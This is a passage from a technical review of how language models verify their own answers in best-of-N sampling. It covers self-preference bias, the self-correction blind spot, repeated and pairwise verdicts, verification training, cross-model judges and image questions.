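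To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs of responses by their difference in perplexity, which is lower for text the judge model assigns a higher probability. Most judges chose the lower-perplexity response more often than people did. For most of the models, this relationship was about the same whether or not one of the responses was their own. A model's own text has low perplexity for that model, so a general preference for probable text could produce self-preference even if the model doesn't recognize its own writing.

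GPT-4's perplexities were unavailable, so the explanation is untested for the model with the largest bias. Most of the other judges date from 2023 and are weak by current standards, though several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also reacted to perplexity more strongly than people did. Most of the conversations had no single correct answer, so some disagreements between the judges and people were matters of taste.

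In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested later models by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in the same style before the comparison. The bias towards a model's own responses fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Wording therefore accounts for much of the bias in these two models, but some remained after the rewriting.

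In best-of-N, all the candidates come from one model and are fairly probable text for it, but some are more probable than others. A verifier that gives familiar text higher scores therefore raises some candidates' scores more than others, which can affect the choice. It favours the same confident mistakes as a likelihood score does, so adding its verdict to that score brings little new information.

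### The same error in someone else's message

Chat models receive a conversation as a sequence of messages, each marked as the user's or the model's own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether this marking affects error correction. Each test puts the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model then answers. If the model corrects the error only in the user's message, it has the knowledge to correct its own.

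Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time in the user version and 20% of the time in the other version, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%, on tests ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics.

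Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, the median response contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median response contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Further training of Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Fewer than 2% of the examples were about mathematics, but the blind spot on mathematics shrank too, so the training seems to have taught a habit of correction rather than new facts. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot, where negative means that they corrected their own reply more often than the user's message.

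The large figure applies to errors that Tsui inserted, many of them obvious. When models had made the errors themselves, moving the error to the user's message led to a correction in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how often the models had the knowledge to correct themselves. The rest went uncorrected even in the user's message, which is consistent with the models mostly lacking the knowledge to see the problem. For natural errors, missing knowledge is therefore probably a bigger cause than whether the message is marked as the model's or the user's.

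A model's bias toward its own answers can affect how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software bugs and rate their correctness. When the patch appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message, AUROC, the probability that a correct patch gets a higher rating than a wrong one, was 0.99. When the model wrote and rated the patch in the same response, AUROC fell to 0.89, and ratings rose most for wrong patches. These comparisons are between patches for different bugs, so they are only indirect evidence about how well a model ranks several patches for the same bug.

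A best-of-N program can avoid most of this effect by putting each candidate into a new prompt. Lu and colleagues did this and labelled every response, including the verifier's own, as a student's answer. Self-verification still gave the smallest gains in their study, so the bias must have other causes too.

### Some self-preference is deserved

A judge that usually writes the better response should usually choose its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified from harmful self-preference with questions that have known answers: competition mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programs. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own responses with those of seven other models. Each judge made every comparison twice, once with each response first.

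Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three sets. The strongest judge, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, chose its own response in 55% of all mathematics comparisons. When exactly one response was correct and the judge chose its own, that choice was correct 97% of the time.

A judge's preference for its own response is harmful when that response is wrong and the other is correct. In these cases, the same Qwen model chose its own response 86% of the time on mathematics, 73% on knowledge questions and 63% on programs. Stronger judges tended to do this more often, particularly on mathematics and knowledge questions, with exceptions such as Llama-3.3-70B, which did so only 34% of the time on mathematics.

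The 86% figure gives equal weight to each of the seven opponents. Weak opponents are rarely correct on a problem that the judge gets wrong, so the 100% rate against five of the opponents is probably based on very few cases. Against GPT-4o, the rate was 53%. The problems that a strong model gets wrong are also the hardest for it to judge, which creates a selection effect. Roytburg and colleagues repeated these experiments, among others, with their control, and the measured bias dropped substantially for judges of all sizes.

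Chen, Wang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about strength. They measured bias as the judge's rate of choosing its own response minus the rate at which three other strong models chose it. Against the same opponent, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters had a bias of 41.7 percentage points, and the version with 14 billion had a bias of 2.1. (The panel of three models is an imperfect standard, since people agreed with it on 74 of 100 samples.)

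A formula from Roytburg and colleagues shows how both results can hold. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's response really is better, u the rate at which the judge chooses its own response when it is worse, and v the rate at which it chooses its own when it is better. Then

overall bias = (1 − a) · u − a · (1 − v)

A strong judge with a = 0.9, u = 0.8 and v = 0.95 has an overall bias of 0.08 − 0.045, or about 0.04. A weak judge with a = 0.3, u = 0.5 and v = 0.6 has a bias of 0.35 − 0.12, or 0.23. The strong judge's overall bias is smaller because it produces far fewer wrong responses, even though it is much more likely to accept the ones it does produce.

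Deserved self-preference is useful when a pool contains candidates from several models, because it favours the stronger model. It can't help a judge choose among candidates from a single model. That requires comparing a correct response with a wrong one from the same model, which none of these studies of self-preference did.

### Whether longer reasoning reduces the bias

In the experiments described so far, Chen, Wei and colleagues had the judges give a verdict without any reasoning. They also had five of these judges reason step by step first, and tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which write much longer reasoning. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each judge chose its own wrong response over a correct one on competition mathematics.

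| Judge | No reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning | Distilled model with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 22.8 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3 | 21.2 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 | 19.3 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5 | 27.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0 | 56.2 | 34.6 |

The rate fell for every judge. It also fell on the knowledge questions, though usually by less. A judge that reasons can solve the problem again and notice the error, which helps more with a calculation than with a missing fact.

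The first two columns give the more direct comparison because the model and its responses are the same in both. The distilled models judged their own responses, so the last column reflects different errors as well as a different length of reasoning.

Other studies found less benefit. Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning with their control and found only limited evidence that it reduces self-preference. In the study by Chen, Wang and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a bias of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Khullar and colleagues varied the amount of hidden reasoning and found no consistent reduction in bias, although they tested only Claude Sonnet 4, on ratings of security risk rather than correctness.

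These results may differ because the studies measured different things. Chen, Wei and colleagues counted every case in which a judge chose its own wrong response. Some of these were cases where the judge had not worked out the answer, which reasoning can fix. Khullar and colleagues measured how much a model's rating changes when the same code is presented as its own work, and solving the problem again does not necessarily remove that difference. Lu and colleagues' verifiers all reasoned before giving a verdict, but the strongest of them still gained almost nothing from checking their own answers.

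## Ways to make self-verification more reliable

A model can give a wrong candidate a high score by chance in a single check, or because it accepts that mistake nearly every time. Repeating the check corrects chance errors, but a mistake that the model keeps accepting needs a different prompt, further training or another model as the judge.

### Many verdicts on each candidate

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) tested repeated checking on a large scale. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to both write and judge the candidates.

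1. Draw 200 candidates per question at temperature 1.5.
2. Ask the model for 50 separate verdicts on each candidate. For each verdict, the model first rewrites the candidate as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then scans it for errors. The candidate's score is the share of verdicts that accept it.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score. If the three best candidates score within 5% of each other and disagree on the final answer, have the model compare them in pairs, 100 times per pair, and return the one that wins the most pairings.

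The table shows how many questions each method answered correctly. MATH is a set of competition problems, and LiveBench is a benchmark with separate sections for mathematics and logic puzzles.

| Benchmark (questions) | One draw | Majority vote | 50 verdicts, no comparisons | 50 verdicts and comparisons | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam (15) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 | 495 |
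| LiveBench mathematics (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 | 137 |

The full method beat majority voting on all four benchmarks, though each result comes from a single run. On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 candidates reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the wrong answer 1. The correct candidate scored 0.98, and no candidate with the answer 1 scored above 0.36. On the LiveBench puzzles, the method still answered 40 questions wrong even though the pool contained a correct answer to each.

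Averaging removes only the random part of a verdict. Let q be the probability that the verifier accepts a particular candidate. The average of K verdicts varies around q with a standard deviation of

√( q(1 − q) / K )

If a model has probability q = 0.8 of judging a candidate correct each time it is asked, the standard deviation of its average verdict is 0.40 with one verdict and 0.06 with 50 independent verdicts. The average therefore approaches q as verdicts are added, but q can be high for a wrong candidate.

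Collecting more verdicts on each candidate makes a verifier's preferences more consistent, even when it prefers a wrong answer. Suppose a verifier accepts a correct candidate 80% of the time, a wrong one with a slip 60% of the time, and a wrong one based on a misconception 90% of the time. With one verdict each and ties broken at random, the correct candidate beats the one with the slip 60% of the time and the one with the misconception 45% of the time. With 50 verdicts each, it beats the one with the slip 99% of the time but the one with the misconception only 8% of the time.

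Zhao and colleagues saw this in other models. They collected difficult cases from their Gemini experiments and compared single verdicts with a vote among five. GPT-4o recognised 31.0% of the wrong responses with one verdict and 30.0% with five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 22.5% to 17.5%. The rate for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that was usually right with one verdict, rose from 68.8% to 79.4%.

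The full procedure cost about $650 per AIME question at the time. Each verdict took about 13,000 tokens, so 50 verdicts on each of 200 candidates took 130 million. On the other benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues first collected ten verdicts per candidate and dropped the weakest candidates. They estimate that this would reduce the cost to about $200.

### Comparing candidates and rewriting them

The pairwise comparisons in the last step help when a lenient verifier gives several candidates nearly the same high score. On MATH, the three best candidates had an average score of almost 0.9, and without comparisons the method did slightly worse than a vote. Language models often overlook an error when reading a solution but can recognise it when told where to look. Comparing two candidates shows the verifier where they disagree, and so where to look, but it can't expose a mistake they share.

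Rewriting a candidate is meant to make loose, meandering reasoning easier to check, but its measured effect was small. When Zhao and colleagues removed the rewriting instruction, the verifier's false positive rate rose from 17% to 18% on 1,080 candidates for MATH problems and from 7% to 12% on 120 candidates for AIME problems. The share of correct candidates rejected rose from 14% to 16% on MATH and from 7% to 11% on AIME. The AIME figures cover only six problems. Checking pieces of a candidate in separate conversations was worse than checking it whole, with a false positive rate of 23% on MATH.

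Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, use comparisons from the start instead of saving them for close calls. The model reads two of its own candidates together and rates each from 1 to 10. Each comparison then gets a weight based on the difference between the ratings:

weight = max( |rating of i − rating of j| / 9, τ )

where τ is a small minimum, so that near-ties still count a little. A candidate's score is its weighted share of wins. If it wins one comparison 9 to 3 and loses another 5 to 6, the weights are 0.67 and 0.11, and its score is 0.67/0.78, or 0.86. An unweighted count would give 0.5.

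The program first compares each candidate with a minimum number of others. It then pairs candidates with similar scores, as a Swiss-system chess tournament does, because those comparisons are the most useful for determining the order. With 16 candidates, Singh and colleagues used 16, 32 or 48 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. On code and mathematics, their method improved accuracy by up to 10% over rating each candidate alone on the same scale.

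The order of the two candidates can sway the judge, so *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a protocol that runs each comparison in both orders, which doubles the computation. If the two orders give different winners, the program picks one at random. The judge can also state no preference, which avoids a forced choice between two correct or two wrong candidates.

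### Training a model to check its own answers

Prompting can only draw on abilities the model already has. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve self-verification itself by training three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with known answers. Each training step works as follows.

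1. The current model writes several answers to each problem, and a program marks them right or wrong.
2. The program discards malformed answers and any problem on which every answer was wrong. From the rest it selects equal numbers of right and wrong answers, spread over many problems.
3. The model judges each selected answer and earns a reward when its verdict matches the program's mark. The GRPO algorithm then updates the model.

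Without the balance in step 2, a model that gets most problems right could earn a high reward by accepting every answer. Drawing new answers at every step also keeps the errors in the training data up to date as the model changes.

Although this training didn't reward the models for solving problems, it made them about as good at solving them as ordinary training did. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks: AMC 2023, Minerva, OlympiadBench, MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The last column gives results for training that alternated between solving and verifying.

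| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained to verify | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 |

The models trained to verify also wrote shorter solutions. The largest model's solutions averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 after ordinary training.

For best-of-N, the trained model has to catch the mistakes it still makes on new questions. The main verification test does not measure this, because the models judged solutions written by a different model, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Verification training raised the smallest model's accuracy as a judge from 45.6% to 62.3% and the largest model's from 64.5% to 69.5%, though ordinary training had already brought the largest model to 68.8%.

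Chen and colleagues tested the smallest model on its own answers. They drew 32 candidates per question on four of the benchmarks and combined the model's verdicts with a majority vote. After verification training, the verdicts raised the vote's accuracy from 3.3% to 6.7% on AIME 2025 (one more problem out of 30), from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on OlympiadBench, and made no difference on Minerva. Before training, they had lowered accuracy on Minerva by 3.6 points and barely changed it on the other three. The trained verifier therefore seems to catch some of its own new errors, but the gains are small and come from one small model.

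The training data may explain part of this. Discarding problems on which every answer was wrong removes examples of the model's most persistent errors, which are the ones it is most likely to accept later. In another test, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into reasoning that models then continued, and the model trained to verify recovered more often than the others. But models may notice inserted mistakes more easily than their own, as Tsui's experiments suggested.

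Singh and colleagues trained one model simultaneously to solve problems and to compare its own solutions, so that the verifier always learned from the solver's current errors. This increased the gains from drawing several candidates by 7% to 9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning and with joint training on judging solutions one at a time. Researchers have also tried joint training on image tasks.

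This kind of training requires access to the model's weights, questions that a program can grade, and extra computation for the verification steps. But after training, each verdict takes no more computation than before.

### A new conversation and hidden authorship

The simplest way to reduce a model's bias towards its own earlier messages is to copy only the question and the candidate answer into a new conversation. This takes little extra compute, since the model only has to read the text again.

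In the code experiments by Khullar and colleagues, the model was best at separating correct patches from wrong ones when it rated them in a new conversation. Moving the rating to a later message in the same conversation helped much less, raising AUROC only from 0.89 to 0.92. Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference by itself, so removing such a label is unlikely to help much.

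Other experiments found a smaller benefit. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same model review them. Reviews in a new session found 27.1% of the errors, compared with 28.3% for reviews in the original session. Reviews in a new session raised fewer false alarms, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. A second review in the original session did worse than a review in a new one. The study was small, and Song excluded one run because its records could not be verified.

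*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) also detected no effect of authorship in four model families. In that experiment, a model decided whether to accept a correction to its own draft after a program had confirmed that the correction was good. Accepting a visible improvement may be easier than finding an error unaided.

When the check has to happen within the same reply, a program can insert a word that usually introduces a correction, such as "But" or "However". Tsui found that both words prompted models to correct some of their errors. This adds almost no computation, but it changes the candidate answer rather than its score.

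A judge may also recognise its own style. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long texts and then compare their answers with other models'. When another model replaced two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms, the judge was less able to recognise that answer and more likely to choose the correct answer when its own was wrong.

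Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in its own style. They expected the bias to shrink further, but it grew. With no style difference to go by, the judges tended to choose the answer whose conclusion they agreed with. Hiding authorship can therefore reduce a preference for familiar wording, but not one that arises because the judge and the answer share a mistake. Hiding authorship is more useful when candidates come from several models, and has little use in ordinary best-of-N, where they all come from the same one. Rewriting each candidate also requires an extra call and risks changing its meaning.

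### Judging one quality at a time

A judge that likes the style of a response may rate everything else about it more highly too. To limit this, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits the decision into five parts. The judge chooses between two responses separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the response that wins at least three wins overall. The judge makes each comparison twice, once with each response first.

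Bias was measured on pairs of responses that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated about equally good. The bias score is how often a judge chose its own response in both presentation orders, minus how often it chose an arbitrary response in both orders when neither was its own. On the four models with the strongest self-preference, the five-part decision reduced this bias by an average of 31.5%. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and averaged less than 20% for the other three. Asking the judge for an explanation before an ordinary verdict did not consistently reduce the bias and sometimes made it slightly worse.

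It is unclear how much of the improvement came from splitting the decision. Yang and colleagues describe the baseline as a direct choice between two responses in one place and as separate scores for each response in another, so the new prompt may have changed more than one thing. The requests also had no single correct answer.

The majority rule could select a wrong answer on questions that have a correct one. A fluent but wrong solution that wins on relevance, depth and clarity would beat a correct solution three to two, despite losing on accuracy and logic. A prompt for mathematics would need to let accuracy override the other criteria. The longer prompt also means that each judgement requires more compute.

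### Choosing a different judge

A different model acting as judge may not share the generator's misconceptions, and Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the judge came from another model family. But the other models available are often weaker, and a weak judge makes more mistakes of its own.

The weaker judge can still be the better choice if it accepts far fewer wrong candidates. In the earlier example, 60% of candidates are correct, and the generator accepts 95% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones, for a precision of 0.67. A weaker model from another family that accepts 70% of the correct ones and 35% of the wrong ones has a precision of 0.75, even though slightly fewer of its verdicts are right (68%, compared with 69%). It rejects more correct candidates, but best-of-N can still select a correct answer as long as some correct ones remain.

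A weaker judge can also save money. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and much cheaper model, check the candidates from Gemini 1.5 Pro, at about $12 per question. Flash's checking beat majority voting 7 to 4 on AIME and 84 to 75 on the LiveBench puzzles, but it was only one question ahead on LiveBench mathematics and four behind on MATH. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than Flash on all four benchmarks when it checked its own candidates.

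In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had other companies' models review the same 30 files with planted errors. One review by Claude and one by another model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from having two different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside reviewer, did no better than Claude on its own work.

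Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Developers train them on much of the same web text, and some also train on the outputs of other companies' models. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question had three equally tempting wrong options, they would agree 33% of the time by chance. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so two strong models may share many mistakes even if they come from different companies.

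### Measuring the bias on real candidates

Self-preference varies so much between models that a general rule can't replace testing each one. Of the 20 models that Yang and colleagues measured, eight favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses and three showed almost no bias. The bias ranged from 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, which favoured its own responses most, to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which favoured its own least.

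A practitioner can run a more direct test with a few hundred candidates.

1. Choose about 50 questions with known answers that resemble the ones the system will receive. Draw eight candidates for each, with the model and settings that the system will use.
2. Mark every candidate as correct or wrong, by program or by hand.
3. Have the generator and an alternative judge each give one verdict on every candidate, in a new conversation and with the same prompt. Keep the correct answers out of the prompt.
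4. Count how many correct and wrong candidates each judge accepts, then compute the false positive rate and verifier gain, the precision minus the share of all candidates that are correct.
5. For each question, pick one candidate at random from those the judge accepted, or from all eight if it accepted none. Compare the results with a majority vote over the same eight candidates.

Step 4 needs only one round of verdicts because, as Lu and colleagues point out, estimating verifier gain does not require sampling answers until a judge accepts one.

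In this invented example, 240 of 400 candidates are correct, so a single draw is correct 60% of the time.

| | Generator as judge | Other model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates accepted | 228 of 240 | 192 of 240 |
| Wrong candidates accepted | 96 of 160 | 48 of 160 |
| False positive rate | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Precision | 228/324 = 0.70 | 192/240 = 0.80 |
| Verifier gain | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Questions answered correctly | 32 of 50 | 37 of 50 |

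The other model accepts half as many wrong candidates and has twice the gain. But the gain is calculated over all the questions together, so part of it may come from separating easy questions from hard ones. The last row avoids this problem and can be compared directly with voting.

Suppose the majority vote answers 36 of the 50 questions correctly. Checking by the generator then does worse than the vote, which needs no verifier. The other model, with 37 correct, beats the vote by one question, which could easily be chance. If the other model was right on six questions that the vote got wrong, and wrong on five that the vote got right, the test doesn't justify adding it as a judge. For essays or programs, where voting is impossible, the baseline is a single draw, which would be correct on about 30 questions. Against that baseline, the other model's 37 would be promising and worth confirming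 on more questions.

Candidates for the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so the 400 candidates provide less evidence than 400 independent ones would. To estimate the uncertainty, a program can draw 50 questions at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recompute every figure with all the candidates for those questions. Repeating this 1,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the results gives a reasonable range for each figure. If the ranges are too wide to support a decision, adding questions will help more than adding candidates per question.

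A generator with a high false positive rate may accept its own wrong answers because it can't solve the questions or because it is more lenient towards its own work. To tell which, the practitioner can have it judge another model's wrong answers to the same questions, preferably from a model of similar strength. If it accepts 60% of its own wrong answers and about 60% of the other model's, it probably can't solve the questions, and hiding authorship will not help. If it accepts only 30% of the other model's, it is more lenient towards its own answers, and a different judge is the more promising remedy.

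## Self-verification when the question includes an image

A vision-language model can answer a question incorrectly because it misreads the image or because it reasons badly from a correct reading. A judge that works only from the text can find bad reasoning but may have no way to detect a misreading.

### Misread pictures and faulty reasoning

Suppose a diagram shows a rectangle 8 cm long and 3 cm wide, and the question asks for its perimeter, which is 22 cm. One candidate reads both lengths correctly but writes 2 × (8 + 3) = 24. Any judge that can do arithmetic should catch this error. Another candidate misreads the 8 as a 6 and writes 2 × (6 + 3) = 18. A judge without the picture has no reason to reject this answer, because the arithmetic is correct. It could detect that the two candidates disagree about the length, but not which one is right.

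*ThinkWise* (2026) sorts models' failures in a similar way. In a perception error, the model misreads key visual information and builds on the mistake. In a reasoning error, the model reads the image correctly but its argument is flawed. In a calculation error, only the final computation is wrong. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) classified the wrong steps in a large set of solutions to image questions in *Grounding the Score*, and found that misreading the image was the most common type.

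*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) automates the distinction between perception errors and reasoning errors. The model first describes what it recognises in the picture, and a separate reasoner then tries to answer from that description alone. If the reasoner fails, the method attributes the error to the description. This assumes that the reasoning is fairly easy once the visual facts are known. On a hard problem, the reasoner could fail even with a perfect description, and the method would misclassify the failure as a perception error.

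### When every candidate misreads the picture

If the encoder blurs the 8 so that it looks like a 6, every candidate may calculate 18, because they all start from the same encoding. Coverage for that question is then close to zero.

In *Diversity Matters*, Tong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how much repeated sampling helps on questions that include an image. They drew 16 responses per question from seven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Voting usually improved accuracy by less than one percentage point when the models answered directly, but added 2 to 4 points when they reasoned step by step. Picking the longest response, or the one that used words such as "alternatively" most often, did not help.

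They explain the small gains by the correlation between responses. Let Z be 1 if one response to a question is correct and 0 if it is wrong, let Z′ be the same for another response to that question, and let p be the average accuracy. Then

ρ = ( E[Z · Z′] − p² ) / ( p(1 − p) )

where E[Z · Z′] is the share of questions on which both responses are correct. Suppose a model reads half of the pictures correctly every time and misreads the other half every time. Then p is 0.5, both responses are correct on half of the questions, and ρ = (0.5 − 0.25)/0.25 = 1. Accuracy stays at 50% however many responses vote. If the model instead has a 60% chance of being right on every question, ρ is 0, and a vote among 15 responses to two-option questions is right 79% of the time. Draws that are independent for each question can therefore still be highly correlated across a benchmark.

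Across the seven models, voting helped less where the correlation was higher. The smaller models gave more varied answers and gained more from voting, while the 72-billion-parameter model gained little. Tong and colleagues attribute the weak results to perception, but correlation alone can't show whether a repeated error came from misreading the image or from faulty reasoning.

Sampling candidates from several models can help, because one model's encoder may preserve a detail that another's loses. Tong and colleagues propose taking the answer from the model whose responses vary least, and report that this beat both voting and the best individual model. The rule could still select a model that misreads the image the same way every time.

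A good scorer can select a correct answer even when the majority is wrong, if at least some candidates read the image correctly. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which the most common answer from an eight-billion-parameter model was wrong on 32% of questions. Three external scorers beat majority voting on that test by 7.2 to 10.8 points. Across the other tests, a scorer's accuracy on a standard reward-model benchmark did not predict how much it improved best-of-N.

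### Choosing with and without the image

In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models can pick the best of their own answers. They tested five small models, which other teams had trained with reinforcement learning to reason about images, on 754 geometry problems from GeoQA and 1,000 questions from MathVista. Each model generated four or eight candidate answers per question at temperature 0.6. It then received the question and all the candidates in one prompt and had to pick the best by number. The researchers ran this selection step once with the image in the prompt and once without it.

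The table shows accuracy in percent. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Benchmark and model | 4 candidates: with image | Without image | Vote | 8 candidates: with image | Without image | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQA, R1-VL-2B | 28.9 | 28.2 | 30.2 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 35.1 |
| GeoQA, R1-VL-7B | 44.5 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 46.2 | 46.9 |
| GeoQA, VLAA-Thinker-3B | 27.5 | 31.6 | 46.4 | 23.5 | 28.0 | 48.3 |
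| GeoQA, VLAA-Thinker-7B | 44.3 | 46.2 | 52.1 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 57.7 |
| GeoQA, VL-Rethinker-7B | 59.9 | 59.8 | 61.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| MathVista, R1-VL-2B | 39.2 | 40.9 | 52.7 | 41.5 | 42.0 | 56.4 |
| MathVista, R1-VL-7B | 59.3 | 63.8 | 65.2 | 61.1 | 63.6 | 66.0 |
| MathVista, VLAA-Thinker-3B | 50.3 | 52.1 | 66.2 | 48.4 | 45.1 | 65.6 |
| MathVista, VLAA-Thinker-7B | 65.5 | 58.2 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
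| MathVista, VL-Rethinker-7B | 75.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 73.9 | 71.4 | 75.6 |

Majority voting beat self-verification with the image in 19 of the 20 comparisons, and its average lead over all 20 was 7.6 points. In the one exception, R1-VL-7B on GeoQA with four candidates, self-verification won by about two questions. Self-verification came closest to voting overall with VL-Rethinker-7B, the most accurate model, where it trailed by 0.4 to 3.2 points.

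Wu and colleagues also claim that the models verify better without the image, but their results don't support this. Accuracy was higher without the image in ten comparisons, higher with it in nine and equal in one. On average, removing the image raised accuracy by 0.1 points.

The benefit of removing the image is reported to be particularly evident on GeoQA, where it averaged 0.9 points. Nearly all of that comes from VLAA-Thinker-3B, and the average difference for the other four models is less than 0.1 points. On MathVista, the image helped VLAA-Thinker-7B by 7.3 points with four candidates and 4.3 with eight, so at least one model seems to have used it. Overall, the image made no consistent difference. One possible reason is that the judge and the generator share the same encoder, so the judge can repeat the generator's misreading of the image.

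VLAA-Thinker-3B's results on GeoQA need a different explanation. Its accuracy was 44.2% with greedy decoding but only 27.5% when it chose among four candidates, much lower than a random choice should score. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's tendency to solve the question again when prompted to choose a response.

If the program counted those replies as wrong, and the model otherwise chose at random among candidates that were correct about 44% of the time, the model would have failed to choose on about 38% of questions, though the paper does not report the actual rate. The low score is therefore better evidence of how well the model follows instructions than of how well it recognises a correct answer.

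The prompt may also have worsened the other models' performance. It required replies to begin with "I choose response [number] because", so each model had to choose before giving any reasons. Reinforcement learning had trained these models to reason first, and several text-only studies found that judges do better when they reason before giving a verdict.

Wu and colleagues also looked for responses in which a model checked its work or went back to fix a mistake. On 19.5% of the questions that VL-Rethinker-7B got wrong, the selection method had passed over a correct candidate that contained such a check. For the other four models, the figure was between 2.7% and 13.0%.

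### Testing answers on altered pictures

If a model makes poor use of the picture when judging answers, a program could instead test how each answer depends on the picture. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (Zheng and Kurban, August 2026) examined a method that alters the picture in ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged, such as cropping it, masking the background, changing the brightness, or slightly rotating or rescaling it. The idea is that an answer based on the picture should survive these changes better than a guess based on the question's wording.

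The program draws eight candidates with step-by-step reasoning from the original picture, then four short answers without reasoning from each of six altered versions. Each final answer A gets the score

score(A) = votes for A among the 8 candidates + 2 × Σ over altered pictures (share of short answers equal to A)

For example, a question about a picture mentions that a seed grows into a tree, but the picture shows a leaf. Five candidates answer "seed" and three answer "leaf", so "seed" wins a vote. If "leaf" makes up three quarters of the short answers for every altered picture and "seed" one quarter, "leaf" scores 3 + 2 × 6 × 0.75 = 12 and "seed" scores 5 + 2 × 6 × 0.25 = 8, so the method would pick the correct answer, "leaf".

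Comparing the method with a vote among the original eight candidates is unfair, because the method also adds 24 short answers. Zheng and Kurban therefore added a control that draws 24 short answers from the unaltered picture and takes a plain vote over all 32 responses. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Vote among 8 reasoned answers | Altered pictures | Control with the original picture |
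|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA, text in photographs | 54.4 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| MATH-Vision, competition mathematics | 25.6 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| MMMU, university-level questions | 49.5 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| ViLP, wording that suggests a wrong answer | 53.2 | 52.3 | 53.7 |

On TextVQA, the method using altered pictures raised accuracy by 31.8 points, while the control, which added the same number of short answers, raised it by 33.2. Zheng and Kurban therefore attribute the gain to the change in answer format rather than to the altered pictures. On ViLP, which is designed to separate visual evidence from guesses based on the question's wording, the method scored 1.4 points lower than the control (95% interval, 0.6 to 2.2 points lower).

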